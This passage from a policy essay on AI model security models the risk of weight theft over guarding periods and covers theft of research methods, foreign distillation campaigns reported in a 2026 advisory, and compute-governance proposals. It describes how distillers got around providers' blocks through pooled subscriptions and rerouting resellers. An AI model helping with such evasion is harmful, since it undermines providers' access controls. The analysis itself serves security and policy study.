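Small groups may have to wait longer than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as the computing budget grows. A state that can spend nearly as much as the leading companies would get most of the benefit, while a criminal group with $1 million would get much less.

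Running a model gets cheaper too. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. An ability can therefore spread from a few well-equipped organizations to ordinary households soon after it appears.

### Eighteen months at 2 percent

With a yearly risk of 2 percent and a guarding period of 18 months, the chance of losing a given model while it matters is

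1 − 0.98^1.5

or about 3 percent. With a period of four months it would be 0.7 percent. Either figure looks far better than the 45 percent that the same yearly risk produces over thirty years.

But the company trains another model the next year, and the exposure starts again. The table shows the chance of losing at least one model while the loss would still matter, if the company introduces one model a year and the risks are independent.

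| Risk per model | After 10 models | After 30 models | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3% | 26% | 60% | 100% |
| Falls by 5% with each model | 22% | 38% | 45% |
| Falls by 10% with each model | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| Falls by 20% with each model | 13% | 14% | 14% |

The first row reaches 60 percent instead of 45 because the guarding periods overlap, so the company is protecting two models for half of each year. If both are on the same servers and one break-in would take both, the thirty-year total is about 45 percent. In either case, the risk still has to fall even when each model is guarded only briefly. The area under the hazard curve must now be finite across the whole sequence of models, so each model has to be safer than the last by a wide enough margin.

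A thief's lead over everyone who waits for an equally capable open-weight model shrinks from 18 months for a theft on the first day to one month for a theft in the seventeenth month. A company with limited space in its best-protected data center should therefore keep the newest model there and move older ones out as open-weight models catch up with them.

Some controls are more useful when a model must be guarded for only a short period. For a 2-terabyte model, capping outgoing data at about 42 kilobytes a second would make copying the weights take the full 18 months. In the earlier example of a key split among five holders, the risk over 18 months is only 3.5 percent even if they never renew their shares, compared with 16.5 percent for an unsplit key. A thief who copies an encrypted file and waits ten years for a quantum computer to decrypt it will probably get an obsolete model. For the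 same reason, the weights of retired models that a company has promised to preserve need less protection.

A company could also cut the risk per model by guarding each model for less time, but that wouldn't necessarily make people safer. If rivals publish an equally capable model after nine months instead of 18, the risk per model falls from 3 to 1.5 percent, even though security hasn't improved and the public gets the dangerous ability nine months sooner.

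### Theft of know-how

A rival who can't steal the weights may be able to steal the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, a term that covers anything from network design to ways of cleaning training data. With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors and defined five security levels for insights, using the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The levels for insights build on the protection of the weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

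Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is small and exists in many forms at once. A training method may be in a company's code, in its design documents and in the memories of the people who use it. A thief can break into a laptop, take a document or start a conversation, and a cap on outgoing data won't stop an idea that takes a few sentences to explain. Experts told the researchers that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through a casual conversation at a party. They also rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

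The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know a whole method. The two lowest levels require little beyond good security practice. The third adds programs to detect insider threats and formal classification of secrets. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such rules would slow research more than the equivalent protection for weights, because researchers need to talk to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

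Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and engineers to turn it into a dangerous model. But unlike a stolen file, which contains only one model, the method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. This advantage lasts until other developers find the same method or a better one, which may take weeks or years.

Secrecy protects a discovery only until rivals work it out themselves. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Knowing that something is possible seems to help rivals a good deal, even without the details.

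### Distillation

A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, without having the weights or the secret methods. The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

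According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They also send requests through resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where the requests come from, and they switch automatically to another route when an American company blocks one. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July. If the accusation is right, some of Fable 5's abilities may have passed into a downloadable model within weeks.

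The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely on any single entry, though it does not refute the overall accusation.

Distillation seems to shorten a rival's lag without eliminating it. Epoch AI estimates that it lets a company reach nearly the same broad abilities with several times less computing, but probably not with ten times less, which is about how far behind in computing some Chinese developers were. The amount of data needed is manageable. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models retain less of the original's ability. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32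 billion weights scored 62.1 percent, and one with 7 billion scored 49.1 percent. Developers also still need to train a model by trial and error for it to reason well in many settings.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Honest customers who were wrongly suspected would then get worse answers too. A company can completely prevent outsiders from distilling its best model only by keeping the model to itself. But that also lengthens the company's lead, and therefore the time the model must be guarded. If that time doubled to three years, the risk of theft per model would rise from 3 to about 6 percent, and thieves would have more reason to try.

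### Control that buys time

Since open-weight models catch up within months, perhaps access control can only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. The case for delaying it is that defenders can use the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses the word adaptation for reducing the harm from AI without changing what AI can do or who has it, for example by patching software. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that how well such measures work depends on how long governments have between learning of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people.

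Suppose defenders need six months to prepare and the model has a lead of seven months. A theft in the second month would leave them four months short, while a theft in the last month would still leave them enough time. If they need two years, even perfect security leaves them 17 months short. Guarding the weights therefore achieves little unless someone does the work of preparing, which happens mostly outside the AI company.

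Defenders can use a lead to fix flaws, but they waste it if the fixes reach users too late. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could later exploit flaws whose fixes had been published but had not yet reached users. Weekly updates may solve that problem for a browser, but old equipment in hospitals and factories is much harder to update within the four to seven months that AISI measured.

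The main objection is that some dangers may have no adequate defense, however long the lead. Protecting a population from an engineered disease takes far more than a software update. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. If a future open-weight model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, a delay of a few months would only postpone the catastrophe.

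### Control without an end date

For abilities like these, Barnett argues that governments need to be able to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because training a model is harder to hide than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. Deleting it would not reassure other states, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Barnett applies the same reasoning to models that are not directly dangerous but could automate AI research well enough to produce one that is.

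Barnett's plan would prohibit training above a set amount of computing, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. Governments would also restrict research that makes training cheaper or easier to spread across many sites, and inspect one another for compliance. The plan is more practical now than it would be after the chips had spread, because few factories make advanced AI chips and most of the chips are in large data centers.

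Limits on computing power would not stay effective without limits on research. If the computing needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in about ten and a half years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, that would take less than three years. The fall would probably be slower at such small scales, since the largest gains have depended on big budgets. Even so, inspectors would eventually have to search for ever smaller clusters or stop researchers from publishing and using better methods. Barnett considers continued progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, and acknowledges that controls on human researchers would be much less effective once AI could do the research itself.

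Such a system could also fail in any year, because chips might be hidden, states might refuse to let inspectors into military sites, or governments might lose interest. To work indefinitely, it would have to keep that yearly risk falling for longer than any company needs to guard a model, but institutions that guard against rare disasters tend to relax. Like government custody of the weights, it could make seizure by officials easier.

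Barnett answers that governments can track chips and prepare inspections at fairly low cost without imposing a halt now, so that a halt remains possible if they later decide they need one. Barnett wants them to start early because the last moment at which this can work may pass without anyone recognizing it. Someone who thinks that access control can only slow the spread of models could also support much of this, because a slower spread gives defenders longer to prepare.

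The disagreement is sharpest when time runs out before defenses are ready. For hacking, that may mean a bad year of break-ins while companies catch up on patches. A company that guards only its own weights gains little if the model can help make a pandemic virus or build a more dangerous successor, because a rival could publish an equal model a few months later.
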